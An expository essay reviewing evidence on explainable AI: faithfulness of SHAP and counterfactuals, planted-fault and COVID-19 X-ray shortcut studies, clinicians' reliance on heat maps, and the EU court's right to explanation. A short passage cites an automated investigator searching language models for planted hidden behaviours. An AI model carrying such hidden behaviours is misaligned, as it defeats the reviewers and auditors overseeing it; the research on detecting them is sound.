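An anchor rule without exceptions describes the model's decisions throughout a region, and so does a guarantee that no input closer than the counterfactual would change the decision. Practical searches for counterfactuals don't provide this guarantee, because they follow the gradient or try nearby inputs until the decision changes, and may miss a closer input that would also change it.

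SHAP uses outputs from much more of the input space than a gradient does, but its values don't determine the averages they are computed from. For d factors, there are d SHAP values and 2ᵈ − 1 averages, so 10 factors give 10 equations for 1,023 unknowns. SHAP can be uninformative even for additive models, which have no interactions. There, each SHAP value correctly gives the height of one factor's curve at the patient's position, relative to the curve's average, but if the curve can have any shape, that height doesn't determine its height anywhere else.

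Günther and colleagues also prove that two models can agree on every real case and still have different SHAP values. This can happen in the hospital where patients have either both signs or neither, because SHAP's random filling creates imaginary patients with only one sign, and the models may treat those patients differently. In the example that Günther and colleagues analyse, the SHAP values give no information about how the model treats real cases.

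A faithful explanation can also be useless. If a hospital explains a risk of 0.8 by stating that the model's output was 0.8, the statement is accurate but rules nothing out. Günther and colleagues therefore also require explanations to be informative. This is a minimum requirement, because their definition doesn't measure how much an explanation reveals or whether a person could use it.

Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are hard to justify for audits or high-risk uses, including those under the EU's AI Act, unless developers add guarantees of this kind. That is reasonable if an auditor has only the explanation, but one who can also run the model is in a better position. Accurate networks with limited curvature also exist. Günther and colleagues cite image classifiers of this type, but do not establish how small the limit must be for an explanation to be useful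 in practice.

A company could also give outside auditors false explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor or a group of users who collect many decisions with their explanations and check whether the two are consistent. The paper proves upper and lower limits on how many queries this takes. The number can be large. If an explanation applies only to a region that contains one case in 100,000, the auditor will need 100,000 random cases on average to find one that could contradict it.

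### Attributions for language models

The retraining test is impractical for large language models. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 ways of ranking pixels at five levels of removal on three image datasets, with five training runs for each combination. The total of 1,350 runs is feasible for an image network from 2018, but not for a model that takes months to train.

Researchers have therefore relied on removing parts of the input without retraining the model, as in the 2025 tests of SPEX and ProxySPEX on masked texts. A model that learned from complete sentences may react to the gaps, as the ImageNet network did, so a good score is weaker evidence about how the model processed the original text. The problem should be smaller for Steerling-8B, which was trained on masked words.

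Researchers can measure faithfulness more directly with attribution graphs. For example, Ameisen and colleagues compared predicted and measured effects in 2025, though only for the changes they tried.

Researchers can also plant a cause in a prompt. In 2026, Young tested chains of thought by adding hints to prompts, and the hints changed thousands of answers. When a hint changes an answer, an attribution method should give it a large share of the attribution. To use this as a test, researchers would first have to ask each question several times without the hint, to exclude answers that changed for another reason.

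Afroogh and colleagues object to post-hoc explanations of deep networks, including language models, for much the same reason as Rudin. They argue that a separate explanatory model is always either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Oh cites related proofs that finding explanations that are both simple and faithful is computationally intractable for most non-trivial models. An auditor can still check a narrow claim, such as that a professor's opinion in the prompt changed the answer, by deleting the opinion, asking the question again several times and counting how often the answer changes.

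## Do explanations reveal faults that nobody suspected?

An auditor who deletes a professor's opinion from a prompt already suspects that the opinion affects the answer, but a reviewer assessing a system before its release often has no specific fault in mind. The network may base its decisions on which scanner was used, a caption or the colour of a background, and the reviewer has to notice this without knowing to look for it.

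Researchers study this by building a fault into a network on purpose and checking whether explanations expose it.

### Four planted faults

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four faults in image classifiers. To create one of these faults, they pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network could then sort empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

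They ran 15 attribution methods on 190 of these pictures and compared each map with an ideal one that marks only the whole background. On a scale where 1 means two images look identical, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, a moderate match. The other two scored below 0.08, although they had done best in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test. When the researchers instead compared each map with the same method's map of the empty background with the animal's place blanked out, these two scored highest, at 0.89 and 0.98. Which method scores best therefore depends on what the researchers count as a correct map.

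The attributions were less useful for the other faults:

- *Wrong labels.* The team swapped the labels of 10% of the training pictures. For every method, the map of a mislabelled picture looked much like the map from a network trained with the right label, with similarities from 0.73 to 0.99.
- *Lost weights.* When the team reset the upper layers of a trained network, some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation hardly responded, like guided backpropagation in the earlier randomisation test.
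- *Unfamiliar inputs.* The team gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits. With integrated gradients, the maps had a similarity of 0.69 to those from a network trained on clothing, but the two rankings of the pixels were uncorrelated. A person would see much the same outline in both.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw pictures, predictions and attribution maps, and rated whether they would recommend the model for sale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of the maps came from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over several noisy copies of a picture.

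| Median rating | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Model that relies on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Model trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The participants were firmest about the wrongly labelled model because they could see that it predicted the wrong breeds. The attributions were of little help there. For the model that relied on backgrounds, most said that the map had not highlighted what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. People who know less about a subject than these participants knew about dogs might not notice wrong predictions so easily.

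### Looking for a tag, and not knowing about it

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a situation closer to the reviewer's in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate children's bone age from hand X-rays, assess arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. For the faulty versions, they added a hospital tag or stripes to every training picture of one class, or blurred the background.

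To check that a network relied on the tag, the researchers pasted the tag onto pictures that the network had put in other classes and counted how often it switched them to the tagged class. They called a network faulty if it switched more than 85% of the pictures, and sound if it switched less than 10% for every planted signal.

A reviewer who suspects the tag can look at the map of a tagged picture. The table shows how similar such maps are to an ideal map that marks only the tag.

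| Method | Hands: faulty / sound | Knees: faulty / sound | Dogs: faulty / sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps from the faulty networks mark the tag, but so do many maps from sound ones. For dogs, the sound network's gradient maps match the ideal map better than the faulty network's do. A reviewer who sees a highlighted tag on a photograph of a dog therefore can't conclude that the network relies on it. The scores don't show how often a person would raise a false alarm, and large dark areas that all the maps share may raise the scores. Once a reviewer suspects the tag, pasting it onto other pictures is a much better test than any of these maps.

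The blurred background was hard to detect even when the researchers knew about it. A heat map can mark the background, but it can't show that the blur is what matters.

If the reviewer doesn't know about the tag and the pictures at hand don't contain it, a map can't highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that faulty and sound networks gave for such pictures. The similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42 for all the methods except guided backpropagation, where it was between 0.64 and 0.75. The team concluded that the methods don't reveal an unknown shortcut. The scores are only indirect support for this, because by the team's own rule of thumb 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, so most of the maps did differ. But a reviewer usually has no sound version of the network to compare with, and even two good networks can give different maps, as the electrocardiogram networks did.

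*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes that conclusion, claiming that some post-hoc explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. It also compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut. This comparison can show that the explanations contain some trace of the fault, but a reviewer with only one network still has to recognise that trace.

The 2022 experiments also tested two alternatives to attribution. *TCAV* measures how strongly a prediction depends on a user-defined concept. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it was less prone to false alarms than the attributions, but it had difficulty detecting the blur. When the researchers tested only the concepts a specialist would normally list, the results for faulty and sound networks were statistically indistinguishable. *Influence functions* rank the training pictures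 by their effect on a prediction. For a tagged picture, the faulty network's top-ranked training pictures included more tagged ones. The tagged pictures also belong to the class the network predicted, so a reviewer who hasn't noticed the tag could find the list reassuring.

Finally, 200 people rated dog-breed models on the same scale from 1 to 5. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The team told only one of two groups that the model might rely on irrelevant signals.

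| Explanation shown | Sound, not told | Faulty, not told | Sound, told | Faulty, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only predictions | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who had not been warned, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median answer for the faulty model from 4 to 3 and left it at 4 for the sound one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked for this group, which is a little harsh, because these two did make people doubt the faulty model. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so a reviewer who gives that answer has not stopped the release, and a developer can't tell from a vague doubt what to fix. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model.

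### The COVID-19 X-ray classifiers

A fault that researchers plant, such as a tag pasted onto every picture of a class, may be easier or harder to find than a real one. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) investigated a fault that nobody had planted. Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Their training X-rays of infected patients often came from one collection and those of everyone else from another. Any difference between the collections, however trivial, then predicted the diagnosis.

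DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way. They used 408 X-rays from a public repository of COVID-19 images, many of them cropped from scientific articles, and 112,120 from a single hospital in the United States. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the team works, they suspected from the outset that networks trained on such data would learn to recognise the source of an X-ray instead of the disease.

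The first evidence came from an ordinary external test. DeGrave and colleagues report an AUC above 0.99 on new X-rays from the same collections, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on X-rays from elsewhere. Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks lost about half, or slightly more, of their advantage over guessing. Simpler networks lost as much. The drop remained when the team counted an external X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so a different definition of the disease doesn't explain the drop.

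In the reverse experiment, the researchers trained networks on X-rays from one region of Spain, expecting fewer differences between infected and uninfected patients' pictures. To their surprise, performance dropped just as seriously at other hospitals. Here too, the positive and negative X-rays came from separate collections.

Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* recounts that the team looked for the shortcuts only after this. They used a version of integrated gradients that averages the attribution over many baselines, which were training X-rays of patients without COVID-19. Some maps highlighted the lungs, where a doctor would look, but others highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows, the corners of the picture, the diaphragm or the shoulders.

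They also trained generative adversarial networks to redraw X-rays from one group to look like those from the other. One network redraws the image while another is trained to distinguish redrawn images from real ones, and reversing the process must restore the original. The redrawing made the lungs cloudier or clearer, which is a real sign of the disease or its absence, but it also changed the side markers and borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the redrawn X-rays to the new group.

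These generated pictures can only suggest which features influence the classifier, because the redrawing networks learn all the differences between the two collections, including some that the classifier may ignore. If several features change at once, the classifier's new answer doesn't show which of them mattered. The team therefore edited single features by hand. When they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost exactly 50% for the negative patient, and fell from nearly 100% to about 99% for the positive one. Moving the shoulders in another negative X-ray to the top corners raised the estimate from about 1 in 76,000 to just under 1%. Both edits had much larger effects than moving random patches of the same size usually did.

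The suspicion came from knowledge of the data, and the external test exposed the fault. The explanations then suggested which features were responsible, and the edits confirmed it. This is useful for repairing a network, but the explanations didn't reveal a fault that nobody had suspected.

DeGrave and colleagues make a stronger case for explanations when they discuss shortcuts that an external test can't catch. Infected and uninfected patients were in different positions in both of their datasets, so a network that used position would keep some of its accuracy at the other hospitals. They also found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. From this they conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease. The evidence for the exact share is thin, because a network's ability to recognise sex doesn't show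 that a COVID-19 classifier uses it, and nobody measured how much of the remaining accuracy depended on position. But the maps did draw attention to position, which the drop in accuracy could not have identified.

### Reading one map at a time

According to the Allen School, Joseph Janizek, a co-author of the study, said that an AI system "might appear to behave well" if someone looks at a handful of X-rays, but that problems become clear only across many.

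A short calculation shows why. Suppose a shortcut decides 1% of a network's cases. A reviewer who reads 20 maps has an 18% chance of coming across even one of those cases:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

A reviewer has to read 299 maps to have a 95% chance of seeing an odd one, and must then recognise it as a sign of a fault. A single highlighted corner among hundreds of normal maps is easy to dismiss as noise.

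Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed a remedy, spectral relevance analysis, in their 2019 paper on the horse classifier. It works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution map for every picture in a class.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar each map is to the others, and let a clustering algorithm sort them into groups.
4. Look at a few pictures from each group and work out what they have in common.

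The word "spectral" refers to the eigenvalues of a matrix, which indicate how many groups there are. The matrix is L = D − W, where W is the table of similarities between maps and D is a diagonal matrix containing the sum of each row of W. The number of zero eigenvalues of L is the number of completely separate groups. For example, if two maps are identical (similarity 1) and a third has nothing in common with them (similarity 0), the eigenvalues are 0, 0 and 2, so there are two groups. Real maps always overlap a little, so the analyst looks for a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump.

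In a collection of 10,000 pictures, a shortcut that decides 1% of cases would affect about 100 explanation maps. If those maps look alike, they form a group, and a reviewer can find it by examining perhaps ten groups instead of 10,000 maps, without knowing in advance what fault to look for. The reviewer then asks why the network treats one group of pictures differently, rather than whether a single map looks odd.

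Clustering can't recover what the attributions leave out, however. If the maps don't distinguish a blurred background from a sharp one, clustering them won't either. A tag that always sits in the same corner produces similar maps, but the maps for a tag that moves around the picture may be scattered over many groups. Some groups will also be harmless, such as one that forms because a few photographs are taller than they are wide, so a person who knows the subject has to decide which groups matter.

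### Searching the data and comparing groups

Some faults are easier to find without explaining any decision. DeGrave and colleagues averaged all the X-rays in each collection, and the differences in side markers and borders were visible in the four average images. A reviewer could have done this before anyone trained a network.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* automates this kind of check. Each "detective" is a network that looks for one particular shortcut, such as the sharpness of the image. If it can separate the positive from the negative X-rays in a dataset better than chance, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available collection compiled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of these three, BIMCV, is related to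 the collection that supplied DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish COVID-19 cases. However, that team had combined those cases with negatives from elsewhere, which can create a shortcut that neither collection contains on its own.

Sharpness is similar to the blurred background that the attribution methods missed, so a detective has a clear advantage for faults of this type. But somebody has to think of sharpness before training the detective. The detective also tests the data rather than the network, so a positive result shows only that a shortcut is available. Showing that the network takes it still requires an experiment on the network.

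The software in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* depends less on someone suspecting a particular fault. Before anyone builds a model, it computes statistics for a large collection of X-rays and suggests which ones people should check by hand.

Reviewers can find faults in a network by comparing its accuracy between groups of cases. The ecancer article *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning rather than detecting true biology* describes an analysis of more than 8,000 patient samples from four types of cancer. A model that seemed to detect mutations in the BRAF gene might instead have learned that they often occur alongside another feature of the tumour, microsatellite instability. Its predictions would then be accurate only where the two occur together. A reviewer can expose this by calculating accuracy separately for patients who have only one of the two.

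A program can repeat this comparison for every recorded feature, so nobody has to suspect microsatellite instability in particular, but testing many features produces false alarms. If the program tests 200 features and flags any difference large enough to occur by chance only 5% of the time, it will flag about ten features on average even when the model is sound. A threshold 200 times stricter would keep the chance of any false alarm at about 5%, but it would also miss small faults. The program also cannot test a feature that nobody recorded, such as a copyright tag.

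### Searches for faults in language models

The image experiments used a small network and ResNet-50, a standard design from 2015, so their scores may not hold for the much larger models that now handle text and images together. For text, Adebayo and colleagues cite Bastings and colleagues, who planted shortcuts in classifiers. The best attribution method depended on the task and the type of shortcut, so a reviewer who doesn't know the shortcut can't use this result to choose a method.

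The automated investigator that Sheshadri and colleagues tested in 2026 is closer to what a reviewer of a current language model needs, because it had to discover an unknown behaviour. Its best detection rate was 58.0%, with a text-based tool. But every model it investigated had a hidden behaviour, so the test could not measure how often it would raise a false alarm on a model without one. A reviewer of an ordinary model needs both rates, because the model may have no hidden behaviour and each false alarm takes work to check.

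### What the reviewers knew beforehand

| Fault | What the explanations showed | What people knew before they looked |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright tag on horse photographs | The tag | Nothing about the tag |
| Planted backgrounds behind birds and dogs | The background | The researchers knew the fault. Participants who didn't were unsure about such a model |
| Planted hospital tag or stripes | The tag or stripes, but also in sound networks | The researchers had to choose pictures that contained them |
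| Planted blur | Little that was reliable | Knowing about it hardly helped |
| Wrong training labels | Almost no change | Participants noticed the wrong predictions instead |
| Side markers and positions in COVID-19 X-rays | Markers, corners and shoulders | The classes came from different collections, and accuracy had fallen elsewhere |

The copyright tag is the only fault in the table that explanations revealed without an earlier warning. It was visible and common among the horse photographs, so people who compared many maps had a good chance of noticing it. A blur has no outline for a map to highlight, and a wrong label isn't in the picture. Reviewers are more likely to find signs of faults like these in how the developers collected and labelled the data.

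## Do people judge decisions better with explanations?

The people who use a system may catch faults that reviewers missed before its release. A doctor, for example, can accept or overrule a network's diagnosis. An explanation should help her accept more of the correct diagnoses and reject more of the wrong ones. Researchers call accepting wrong outputs over-reliance and rejecting correct ones under-reliance.

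Stated trust is a poor substitute for this measure. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which "explanations" with no information in them produced about as much trust as genuine ones. Agreement with the system is a poor substitute too, and it can even make an increase in accuracy misleading. For a yes-or-no decision, a person's accuracy with the system's help is

accuracy = p · a + (1 − p) · r

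where p is the share of the system's outputs that are correct, a is the share of correct outputs the person accepts, and r is the share of wrong outputs the person rejects. Suppose a network is right in 84% of cases, and a doctor accepts 85% of its correct outputs and rejects 60% of its wrong ones. Her accuracy is 81%. If explanations simply make her agree more often, so that a rises to 95% and r falls to 50%, her accuracy rises to about 88%. She is no better at telling right from wrong, and an instruction to trust the network more could have had the same effect. An experiment therefore has to report a and r separately.

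### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that in earlier studies reporting a benefit from explanations, people did better with an explained AI than alone, but the AI would have done better still on its own.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with an explained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
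| Predicting a person's income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Nutrition prediction | 46% | 75% | 74% |

They therefore designed an experiment in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. The 1,626 online workers either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME or a human expert highlighted influential passages, and for the logic questions an expert wrote a short argument. On the reviews, workers earned a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, so copying the AI, which was right 84% of the time, was not enough.

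On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when LIME also highlighted the words behind the recommendation. With about 100 people in each group, the true effect of the highlights probably lies between a loss of 2.5 points and a gain of half a point. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either.

The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations helped when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help, which may have taught them to rely on the AI less.

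Participants' opinions were again a poor guide to their accuracy. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw one type of expert explanation rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but the first group was not significantly more accurate.

### Readable models and large mistakes

Rudin's alternative is a model that people can read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such a model helps its users. Across four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear formula. Some saw the formula with its coefficients, while others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the formula used either two features or eight. All participants in an experiment saw the same apartments and predictions.

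People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature version as a black box. On ordinary apartments, both groups would have done better by copying the model.

The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. This gap appeared in three of the four experiments and, based on their test statistics, was between 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect.

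Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. The extra numbers may have distracted people from the odd layout. People who had just worked out the formula's prediction may also have stayed close to it when making their own estimate. If the second reason is right, being able to predict a model, which Zerilli considers a main benefit of explanations, can lead people to repeat the model's mistakes.

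The same study also supports readable models. The researchers read the formula's coefficients, saw that it would fail on an apartment with too many bathrooms, and designed the test apartments accordingly. They were checking the whole formula for weaknesses, as a reviewer would before release, while the participants were pricing one apartment at a time.

### Hospital clinicians and a biased model

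Online workers have little at stake and no expertise, so a study of professionals is stronger evidence. In 2023, the medical journal JAMA published a randomised experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. The Hospitalist, a trade publication, reports that 226 of them saw an AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. The explanations were heat maps of the X-ray.

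Each clinician also saw three cases with predictions from a deliberately biased model, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary from a US government health agency. One such model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density.

The clinicians were about 73% accurate without AI. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports most of the changes from that figure, and Afroogh and colleagues report the change for the biased model with explanations.

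| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Results were slightly better with heat maps in both rows, but the differences are too small to be convincing. With three biased cases and three possible diagnoses, each group made about 2,000 judgements about the biased models, so a gap of two or three points could easily arise by chance. Even if the 2.2-point gap is real, the heat maps prevented only about a fifth of the harm.

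This is a serious problem for regulators who count on clinicians to notice faulty reasoning. The heat maps showed that the model was relying on bones instead of lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Jabbour thinks this happened because a clinician has to understand both what the heat map shows and what that implies about the model.

### What experts and laypeople look for

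*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) studied what people look for in an explanation. The researchers asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to imagine that an organisation had hired them to recommend or reject image classifiers. One task was to distinguish pneumonia from a collapsed lung on X-rays. The other two involved butterflies, and the researchers made some participants experts by teaching them to tell the butterflies apart.

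The researchers drew the highlighted regions by hand so they could choose whether each explanation agreed with expert knowledge. They also gave each explanation a very high or very low faithfulness score and told participants how to read the score. Participants answered on a scale from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

Experts trusted a model more when its explanation agreed with what they already knew. On the X-rays, doctors rated a model 1.8 points higher if a faithful explanation highlighted the expected part of the lung. Highlighting that part still raised the rating by 1.1 points when the faithfulness score showed that the explanation misrepresented the model. One doctor wrote that the heat map mattered more than "any F value stats", meaning the faithfulness score.

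Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople's trust followed faithfulness instead. The evidence for this is weaker, because only one of four tests was significant and neither of the two X-ray tests was. The laypeople also saw a faithfulness score, which users of real systems rarely have. The result suggests that people without relevant knowledge will use such a score, not that they can recognise a faithful explanation on their own.

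The experts' habit is dangerous in two situations. First, the explanation may be plausible but unfaithful, like a heat map that highlights the lung when the network relied on a hospital tag. Second, the explanation may be faithful while the model shares a mistake with the profession. Jenna Wiens, one of Jabbour's co-authors, gives the example of records in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A network trained on these records could learn that women have a lower risk. A doctor who believes the same would find "low risk, because the patient is a woman" sensible and accept the error. The doctor's agreement adds no independent evidence, because the doctor's belief and the network's output come from the same flawed diagnoses.

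The doctors in this study gave lower ratings to models whose explanations highlighted the wrong region, while the clinicians in Jabbour's study often followed a model whose explanations did the same. The difference may be due to the task. Han and colleagues asked people to judge a model, and drew regions that were obviously right or wrong, whereas Jabbour's clinicians had to diagnose a patient, with the model as only one source of information.

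### Newer studies and explanations in prose

Later research has found more cases in which explanations help, although the gains are small. A scoping review of AI in medicine, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, covers 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. This count gives small and large studies equal weight and doesn't estimate the size of the effect, but it shows that a general benefit hasn't been established.

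Two studies of melanoma diagnosis got different results, though both used explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's reasoning. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, the AI's predictions raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations increased trust and confidence but did not significantly improve accuracy further. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. With explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

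*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps, but the additional increase with the maps was not significant. The review rated only eight studies, about 16% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias.

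The best result for explanations comes from a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, which Hatherley and colleagues cite. Radiologists who looked for lung lesions were 4.7 points more accurate with heat maps than with the AI's predictions alone. Experts with explanations were also more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. Both a and r in the formula above went up, so more agreement alone cannot explain the gain.

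Explanations can help laypeople too. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and colleagues, 2025), 4,302 online participants classified radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and explanations improved their performance. Participants could compare the explanation with the text of the report, which fits the conclusion of *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* that explanations help mainly when they let people check whether an output is correct. A highlighted sentence in a report often allows this check, but a highlighted patch of lung shows only which area the network relied on, so the doctor still has to work out whether the diagnosis follows.

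Explanations in fluent prose carry a greater risk of over-reliance. Afroogh and colleagues cite research in which explanations from language models made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes earlier studies in which people tended to believe long, plausible-sounding explanations without checking their accuracy or logic. According to *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a wrong written explanation can reinforce a misleading highlight on an image, although people are more likely to question the AI when the two conflict.

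These results make it hard to defend a general claim about whether explanations help. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) similarly finds that the value of AI support depends on the task. It recommends measuring how well people perform and recover from the AI's errors, in addition to their confidence and trust.

### One-off users and trained reviewers

Defenders of explanations can reply that most of these experiments tested people who were new to the system and would never use it again. Bansal and colleagues' participants spent about 17 seconds on each review and 13 minutes on the whole experiment. Jabbour's clinicians saw nine cases. Hatherley and colleagues want hospitals to introduce AI tools carefully and give clinicians regular practice with them, which a short survey can't reproduce. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also warn that data scientists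 or domain experts might behave differently from their lay participants.

Short exposure may be part of the explanation, but it is not all of it. Bansal and colleagues told participants after each of 50 reviews whether they had been right, so they had a chance to learn when the AI failed. Jabbour's clinicians were also experienced at reading patients' records and X-rays, though not necessarily heat maps. Training in heat maps might have helped them, and an experiment could test this by giving half of a group several weeks of practice with known faults.

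Even if training works, the existing results may still apply to ordinary use. A busy hospital doctor may get little training and have only a few minutes per patient. *From Text to Trust* (2025) notes that people under time pressure may follow AI suggestions blindly, which makes their decisions faster but less accurate. The case for training is more convincing for a regulator or an accident investigator, who can spend days on one system.

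### What has reduced over-reliance

Several changes to how and when people see the AI's output have made them more critical of it:

- *Judging first.* In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, people priced every apartment before they saw the model. Those who could read the formula then corrected its large mistakes as well as those who couldn't. Hatherley and colleagues recommend this approach, or a forced wait of 30 seconds before the AI's recommendation appears, citing work by Buçinca and colleagues on ways to make people think analytically.
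- *Warnings about unusual cases.* In the fourth experiment, some people saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They moved further from the model's inflated price, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.
- *Arguments for the other answer.* Bansal and colleagues tested explanations that also highlighted evidence against the recommendation when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.
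- *Causal explanations.* *AI Knows Best?* cites an experiment in which explanations in terms of causes helped people notice that the AI was wrong.

The evidence for judging first is indirect, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared separate experiments that also differed in other ways. The evidence for warnings is stronger, because they randomly assigned people to see the warning or not. But the researchers already knew which apartments the model would misprice. A hospital would need a second program to recognise unusual patients, and that program would not warn about a fault that affects ordinary patients, such as the underdiagnosis of women.

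The result for arguments on both sides shows that doubt alone isn't enough, because a person who rejects the AI's answer still has to find the right one. When there are only two possible diagnoses, rejecting one leaves the other, but rejecting one of four options on a law question still leaves three to choose from.

Another approach is to show people only the parts of an explanation that match their own reasons for a decision. *From Text to Trust* cites a study in which this reduced over-reliance. But the approach could backfire with experts, because a doctor who sees only the reasons she already accepts is unlikely to notice a mistake that she and the network both make.

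## Can an explanation show that a decision about a person was wrong?

Unlike a doctor, who can overrule a network, the person affected by its decision can only ask for the reasons and try to challenge them. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the court papers as CK. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her showed that her credit standing was very good. Yet the refusal was apparently based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

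### What the Court of Justice requires

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to explain its assessment. The firm replied that this would reveal a trade secret, but a federal court ruled against it in October 2019. Vienna's city council then refused to enforce the ruling, although the firm had told CK nothing more.

CK sued again, and a Vienna court asked an expert what the firm would have to disclose. The expert listed her personal data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this, the firm would also have to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

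The Vienna court referred the case to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judges recognised a "genuine right to an explanation" under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The right applies when a decision rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects someone. The company must then explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to that person's data, so that the person can contest the decision.

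Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, because a layperson could not understand them. Handing over all the weights of a deep network would fail for the same reason. A company also can't refuse to explain a decision because its system is complex. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

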